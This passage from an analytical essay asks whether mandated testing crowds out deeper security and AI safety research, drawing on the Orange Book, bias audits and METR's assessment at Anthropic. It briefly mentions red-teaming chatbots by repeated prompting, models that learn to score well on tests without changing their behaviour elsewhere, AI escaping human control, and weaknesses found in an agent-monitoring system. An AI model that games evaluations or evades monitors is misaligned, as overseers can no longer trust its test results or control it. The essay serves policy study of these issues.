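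The clearest complaint about lost research effort came from Walker, who had started the scheme. The center approved certain software tools for proving that designs were secure. Approved tools came under export controls, which restricted who could see or use them. Their makers also had to convert them to run on Multics, the system the center used, while the rest of the computing world was moving to stand-alone machines. Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the conversions "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology. This is close to the displacement critics fear, because people who could have improved the tools were adapting them to the evaluators' computer. But Walker gave no figures for the time lost, and others involved in developing the tools saw the center's support more favorably.

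Some government agencies had predicted that an official standard would stifle research. Schaefer concludes that publishing the standard was an important step in promoting research and development, because companies would resist building secure systems without an established standard to meet. He helped write the standard, but he also describes its failures at length.

### "C2 by '92" and the VAX kernel

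Under the Orange Book, companies were expected to start with a low grade and work upward. Most existing products could aim for C2, which required individual accounts, controls on who could use which files, and a record of users' actions. B1 added the secrecy labels that Bell and LaPadula's rules depend on, and the center's staff called it "training wheels" for the higher grades. The higher grades required a system designed for close analysis, and the top grade, A1, also required a mathematical proof about the design.

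Few companies climbed very far. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had a grade of B2 or higher. In 1987 the government had decided to create demand for C2 products, by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use them. The slogan was "C2 by '92". These are the evaluations that the center completed, added up from Lipner's yearly counts:

| Grade | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 |
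|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | 13 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 |

The highest grades made up a larger share of evaluations in the later period, 21% compared with 15%. But several of the later evaluations were of new versions of the same products, and Lipner says that nobody was starting new systems aimed at B2 or above. This suggests that counting certificates is a poor way to measure deep work.

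One could argue that the C2 rule drove out higher-grade products, because agencies that could satisfy it with C2 had less reason to pay for anything better, and companies had less reason to build it. But the order of events suggests that the scarcity of high-grade products also led to the rule. Lipner thinks the government may have turned to C2 because there were so few of them, or so few graded products of any kind.

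Demand for the higher grades was already weak. In the mid-1980s IBM built a B2 version of an operating system called Xenix, then gave it to Walker's new consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never broke even. When Honeywell moved SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 grade would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company stopped doing formal proofs. Government customers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Schaefer tells of a procurement officer who wouldn't let the Air Force ask for a B2 system because only Multics qualified, which the officer considered anticompetitive.

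The best-known casualty is Digital's security kernel, which the company conceived in 1981 for its VAX computers. The kernel would let one computer act as several separate ones, so that people working with secrets at different levels could share it. Its developers included Paul Karger, who had broken into Multics with Schell. Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that they wanted the kernel to meet the A1 requirements and still run Digital's ordinary software. They kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network. Customers began full field tests in late 1989, and the tests went well, but Digital canceled the kernel in 1990.

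Steven Lipner, the manager who made that decision, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that too few customers would have bought the kernel for Digital to make a profit. Export controls would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The VAX model it was designed for had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, a common way to connect computers, and potential customers objected. Many people had also moved from large shared computers to their own workstations, which made the kernel's main purpose less important. Digital planned to fix these problems, but Lipner didn't think it would ever recover the cost.

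Lipner had a decision to defend, and some members of the project thought there were enough customers. But the other causes are convincing, and he didn't give "C2 by '92" as a reason. The policy might still have reduced demand for the kernel by giving agencies a cheaper way to comply. The size of that effect depends on how many agencies would have bought an A1 system if C2 hadn't been enough. Agencies had waived requirements earlier, which suggests that the number was small.

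Digital might never have started work on a secure system without a grading scheme. Government experts had been discussing secure systems with computer companies since the late 1970s, and the A1 grade gave Digital's developers a target. The prospect of a government market may have drawn companies into deep work that they abandoned when the customers didn't appear. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which a secure product took so long to build and evaluate that it was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Few people bought it, and the low sales raised its price further.

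It also isn't obvious that the abandoned research was the most valuable kind. Lipner writes that the Orange Book diverted much of the research community's effort into "blind alleys", including mandatory secrecy rules and mathematical models of them. Commercial customers didn't want these controls, and an experiment with military messages showed that a system following Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. On this view, the grading scheme's mistake was to keep researchers working on secure kernels for too long. Schaefer, by contrast, regrets the loss of those systems and argues that ordinary commercial software remained much easier to attack. Lipner doesn't say what the researchers would have discovered if they had worked on something else, so it is hard to tell how much was lost.

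The low grade also had benefits. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, credits "C2 by '92" with spreading basic protections to more systems, including Windows NT, on which later versions of Windows are based. Lipner calls it an open question whether companies would have added such features anyway. If not, modestly improving the security of millions of computers might have been worth more than making a few dozen nearly impenetrable.

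### Research outside compliance budgets

By the late 1990s, a growing number of people outside the government's evaluation scheme were looking for flaws in commercial products. According to Lipner, their discoveries showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the body that had taken over the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. So the routine evaluations hadn't prevented this outside research, which helped to discredit them.

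Penetration testers do research too. Between 2002 and 2008, Haroon Meer and colleagues built tools for smuggling data through databases, and the card companies introduced their testing standard in the middle of that period. The mandate evidently didn't reduce the group's work to running scans, though they might have built even more without it.

Some deeper research, such as developing an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day), takes more time than a compliance test's budget covers, so it needs other funding. Since 2014, Google has employed a team called Project Zero to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Such work depends much less on the requirements of laws or card companies, although such teams may compete with testing firms for the same people.

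A testing firm also has a commercial reason to publish. Customers struggle to judge a penetration test, but they can see that a firm's staff found a serious flaw that everyone else missed. The flaw is usually in another company's product, so publishing it seldom offends the firm's clients. An auditor who argues for a stricter accounting rule is more likely to be criticizing her own clients' practices. This difference could help explain why security firms kept publishing in a competitive market while audit firms wrote less.

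However, most of these examples involve finding flaws, which is close to what testers already do. They are weaker evidence about the work of designing systems that resist attack in the first place. That work did survive, at least in universities and research institutes. Neumann and Watson (2010) announced in *Capabilities Revisited* that SRI, a research institute in California, and Cambridge University had begun a project to build a highly secure system from the hardware up. Peter Neumann had worked on SRI's "provably secure" operating system in the 1970s. The new project's basic approach was an old one that had seen little practical use, so the long interval may have delayed useful work, but researchers hadn't lost the idea.

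### How strong the case is

The case that routine testing displaces deeper research is strong only where a mandate is sudden, the same people do both kinds of work, and employers can't quickly train more of them. Sarbanes-Oxley met all three conditions, and the resulting shortage of accountants still eased within about six years. If AI research and testing depend on the same few experts, a similar shortage is reasonable to expect, and it could last longer because researchers usually take longer to train than accountants.

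There is much less evidence that testing permanently reduces research. The history of the Orange Book comes closest, because evaluators' demands used up the time of people building secure systems. But the same scheme had encouraged companies to start building them, and other problems would probably have ended many of the projects anyway. A better study would follow the approach Duguay and colleagues used for nonprofits, comparing research groups that shared staff with testing firms to groups that didn't, before and after a mandate. It would also have to judge the quality of the research, because a group could publish just as many papers while choosing easier problems.

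## Whether AI evaluation is the same kind of market

AI evaluation includes different kinds of work. An online shop that runs a chatbot on another company's model might pay a security firm to spend a week trying to make the chatbot reveal other customers' orders. Thousands of other shops need the same test, and many firms could carry it out. A company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models, might let outside researchers study its unreleased systems for months. Only a handful of companies build these models, and some of their evaluators take no payment from them.

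Arguments from auditing and penetration testing often treat the shop's market and the frontier market as one. The shop's market looks a lot like the one for penetration testing and probably has the same weaknesses, but the frontier market is more unusual.

### Testing AI products

Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) went to DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023 and 2024 to find out what people meant by "AI red-teaming". In computer security, a red team imitates an attacker and tries to break into a particular system or network. CSET (2024) found that in AI, the phrase had mostly come to mean typing prompts into a language model to see whether it would misbehave.

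A tester who only tries prompts might get the shop's chatbot to insult a customer or promise a refund the shop doesn't offer. She could easily miss that the chatbot's database account can read every order, or that an attacker can reach the model without going through its safeguards. CSET says that testing a model with prompts and attacking the software around it require different expertise, and that neither can replace the other. A firm that sells the shop a week of prompt testing as a full security test is much like one that sells a vulnerability scan as a penetration test.

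Prompt testing is also easy to automate. Britain's AI Security Institute and Microsoft both offer software that sends a model many prompts repeatedly, because a model may refuse a request nine times and agree the tenth. But the software can't decide which failures matter. At a DEF CON contest in 2024, entrants had to prove that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers, and judges spent the whole weekend assessing the reports by hand. A firm trying to lower its price would save most by cutting that kind of human work, and the customer would still get a report listing thousands of prompts.

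Customers have little to compare such reports against. CSET (2025) describes a workshop where people from companies, universities and government acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no best practices. CSET wants testers to be able to show that one system was red-teamed well compared with another, which is roughly what a customer choosing between two firms needs to know.

One of CSET's suggestions, running the same test on a version of the model without safeguards, might help. Suppose 10 of a tester's 100 attacks succeed against the normal model. If 90 succeed against the unprotected version, the safeguards are stopping most of the attacks that would otherwise work. If only 12 succeed, the attacks were weak, and the low success rate against the normal model is little evidence that it is safe. The comparison therefore assesses the tester as well as the model. But a company that rents its model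 from another company usually can't get an unprotected version.

Product testing may have one advantage over penetration testing, because customers use a chatbot all day and some of them will publish its worst answers. A tester who missed an obvious flaw could therefore be embarrassed within weeks, although a leak of customer data might go unnoticed for as long as any other break-in.

### How the markets differ

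| | Financial auditing | Penetration testing | AI product testing | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of demand | Laws, investors and lenders | Card-industry contracts, large customers, some laws | Business customers, fear of embarrassment, a few laws | Developers' promises, public pressure, EU rules |
| Number of buyers | Many thousands | Many thousands | Potentially many thousands | A handful |
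| Who funds the work | The audited company | The tested company | The company that makes or uses the product | Donors, governments and developers |
| How soon a missed fault shows | Often within a few years | After a break-in, if anyone notices it | Often within weeks | Within weeks for ordinary flaws, perhaps not for years for catastrophic ones |
| Stability of the standard | High | Fairly high for compliance tests | Low | Very low |
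| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor | Mostly to the client, under the contract | Mostly untested | Mostly untested |
| Supervision | Strong for public companies | Weak, except for some tests of financial firms | Very weak | No supervisor inspects the evaluators |

The most important difference may be the number of buyers. A European audit mandate could bring in thousands of small companies, and small new audit firms opened to serve them. A mandate covering six AI developers can bring in only six clients, so if frontier evaluation grows, it will have to be mainly through longer, deeper or more frequent evaluations. That is closer to how auditing grew under Sarbanes-Oxley.

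Frontier developers also know more about their models than almost anyone they could hire, so they can usually tell a good evaluation from a superficial one. The governments, business customers and members of the public who read the results can't. This makes frontier evaluation much more like a market where the customer only wants a certificate than a market for lemons, because a developer that wants an easy evaluation will know where to find one.

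Donations also protect an evaluator from price competition, because rivals can't undercut one that charges nothing. But commercial firms may struggle to compete with a respected nonprofit that works for free, and the nonprofit can grow only as fast as its donations.

Without a stable standard, it is hard to say what a minimum-standard test would be. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of their models' behavior, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without changing how they behave elsewhere. Developers also rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm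 or refute.

A financial auditor's opinion doesn't go out of date, because it covers a year that has already ended, but an opinion about an AI model can. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer changes its model or the software around it. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. That would suit software better than a yearly certificate, but somebody would have to keep monitoring the system after the evaluation ended.

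AI evaluation has no standard yet, so no one can do only what the standard requires. This gives some protection against box-checking, but it may not last. Once a government writes a method into its first rule, every developer could end up paying for that method, even if its only advantage is that it is the easiest to describe.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest experiment so far with mandatory testing of AI products. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to buy a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates in advance that they use the tools.

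The law requires the auditor to compare selection rates. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor makes the same comparison across racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

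*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 of them (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool fits that description. An employer that decides against an audit doesn't have to announce it. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has interpreted the law narrowly, or is ignoring it. An employer that had an audit and disliked the results also had a reason not to publish them, because the numbers might help a rejected candidate sue.

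For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, and concluded that the law hadn't created an effective auditing regime. It didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who qualified as an independent auditor, so auditors, software makers and employers had worked out for themselves what it required. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and people disagreed widely about who should count as a legitimate auditor.

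The city did little to find out whether employers were complying. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know an employer used. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

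Lam and colleagues, who sell bias audits, complained about lenient rivals, but the more basic problem seems to have been that many employers bought no audit at all. This doesn't fit the usual story of a mandate that fills a market with cheap tests. Banks could cut off a shop that had no scan, and the New York Stock Exchange could refuse to list a company without an auditor, but no one had similar power over New York's employers. A mandate seems to create a large market only when somebody who matters to the customer will notice a missing certificate.

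### The demand created by December 2026

Frontier developers would find it harder to escape a regulator's notice because there are so few of them. By December 2026, they faced three sets of actual or proposed requirements for outside evaluations.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. A code of practice published in 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

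The second exception resembles the one for threat-led penetration tests and likewise weakens the rule when evaluators are scarce. The code requires evaluators to have suitable expertise and access, which is more than New York's law requires of auditors. But each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31 under a voluntary agreement with the White House, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they are to form an internal team to monitor safety and announce how they will introduce controls on their models. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

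Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the agreement sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit. The January standards cover the companies' own controls, not the auditors' work. A company could apparently keep its promise by signing a contract with almost anybody. Four weeks is also little time to find an evaluator, agree on access and check for conflicts of interest, so the deadline favors companies that already have an evaluator and evaluators with staff to spare.

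*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in who would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations, so they would create a market for private testers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

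| Measure | Binding in December 2026 | Who tests | What it says about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, on employers that use the tools it covers | An independent auditor | Sets the calculation but no passing score |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding; developers choose whether to sign the code | The developer and outside evaluators | General requirements for expertise and access |
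| White House agreement | No | An auditor the company hires | No published standard for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | No, a bill | Independent verification organizations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | No, a discussion draft | Government evaluators | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

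Of these, the SAFE AI Act would do most to define quality, and its evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for work. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills and say its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. That is a long wait when models improve every few months, but the delay would also give the government some time to recruit and train people. The White House agreement takes effect sooner but gives evaluators almost no time to prepare.

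Some of the demand could also come from governments as customers. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits of the frontier systems they buy, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defense. Purchasing departments that refuse to sign a contract without an audit would act as the gatekeepers New York's law lacked.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest frontier evaluation so far came out of a voluntary arrangement, in which METR sought to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could advance faster than people can keep it safe.

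According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

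METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

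An evaluator doing the minimum would be unlikely to have attempted this. METR had to decide how to measure something with no agreed measure, and it published the results that weakened its estimate as well as those that supported it.

METR also checked Anthropic's public claims. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that "less than two" was accurate but "about two"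 would have given readers a better idea of the evidence.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

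In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access afterward. That is one developer's behavior over a few months, but it counts against the idea that an evaluator has to flatter a developer to be invited back.

### What the redactions hide

Readers can't check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. METR was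 allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the evidence shows how to make AI research faster, publishing it could worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding material that was only embarrassing, and outsiders have no way to tell the difference.

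Redaction isn't always this severe. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from what it points out.

Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either, but investors can give auditors' opinions some weight because PCAOB inspectors can demand the files. No such inspector can demand METR's unredacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers' boards, and in some cases regulators, should get the full version of an audit when the public gets a redacted one. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thinks Congress should subpoena the complete report. Either kind of access would give readers more reason to trust METR's judgment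 without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

Besides the redactions, METR was limited by not having unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so dropping the check isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But a company that can drop a question halfway through has even more control over scope than a customer who leaves a server out of a penetration test, because it can see how the work is going before deciding what to exclude.

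Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own statements that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

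That last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, whom the banks can't ask to leave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but it calls the new arrangement "employee-like access", and a company can dismiss its employees.

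METR's assessment is good evidence that a frontier evaluation can go far beyond any existing requirement when the evaluator is curious and the developer cooperates. It is much weaker evidence about evaluations bought to satisfy a rule, because METR chose a question it considered important and took no fee. An auditor hired in late December to meet a White House deadline may not choose the question and may be paid for the work.

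### Jobs and money

Developers and government institutes seem to be advertising many more jobs in evaluation, red-teaming and risk assessment than they used to, but it is hard to estimate what share of AI safety work these jobs represent. Depending on the employer, an "evaluation engineer" may write software that runs standard tests or invent ways to find out whether a model is hiding something. Some of the jobs are closer to computer security or legal compliance than to AI safety research. A job that nobody is qualified to fill can also be advertised for months without anyone being hired, which can make the field look as if it is growing.

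Funding is no easier to divide, because a donation to METR pays for both standard measurements and new research methods. The assessment at Anthropic was arguably both. Much of the spending takes place inside AI companies, which have little reason to separate the cost of testing a model from the cost of building it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates growth for technical staff as a whole, so its estimate doesn't show whether evaluation was growing at the expense of other work.

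Even a reliable estimate of evaluation's share of the field would be a weaker sign of crowding than several teams repeating nearly the same test, or qualified evaluators being unable to find a developer willing to work with them. If the share rose from 20% to 40%, the newest evaluators might still be achieving more than they would elsewhere.

At the frontier, another sign of shortage is that the same small organization, METR, is needed in so many places. METR lists among its recent work an investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same year, it ran the pilot at four developers and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also worked with Redwood Research on a three-week exercise that found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

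The number of people needed isn't enormous, though. METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction. If each kind took as much work as METR's assessment, auditing the six companies in the White House agreement once would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 people for a year. Auditing them every three months would take nearly 60 people. If METR's team was four times too small, as a critic like Gyges might suspect, the quarterly audits would take about 230.

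An accounting network could hire 230 people without much trouble, but finding 230 who could do what METR's team did would be far harder. Most of them would have to come from other technical work on AI, including safety research. How much research this hiring displaced would depend on whether the new evaluators worked on open questions, as METR did, or repeated a fixed set of tests.

Some evaluators may come from outside alignment research. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Consultants who move into AI evaluation from other kinds of assurance don't take anyone away from alignment research. They may be well suited to checking whether a developer follows its own procedures, but less suited to finding out what a model can do.

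Product testing could become crowded much sooner. The software is free, beginners can learn to write prompts quickly, and any security firm can add "AI red-teaming" to its services. A new graduate might find dozens of firms competing to test chatbots while a frontier developer in Europe truthfully reports that it can't find a qualified evaluator.
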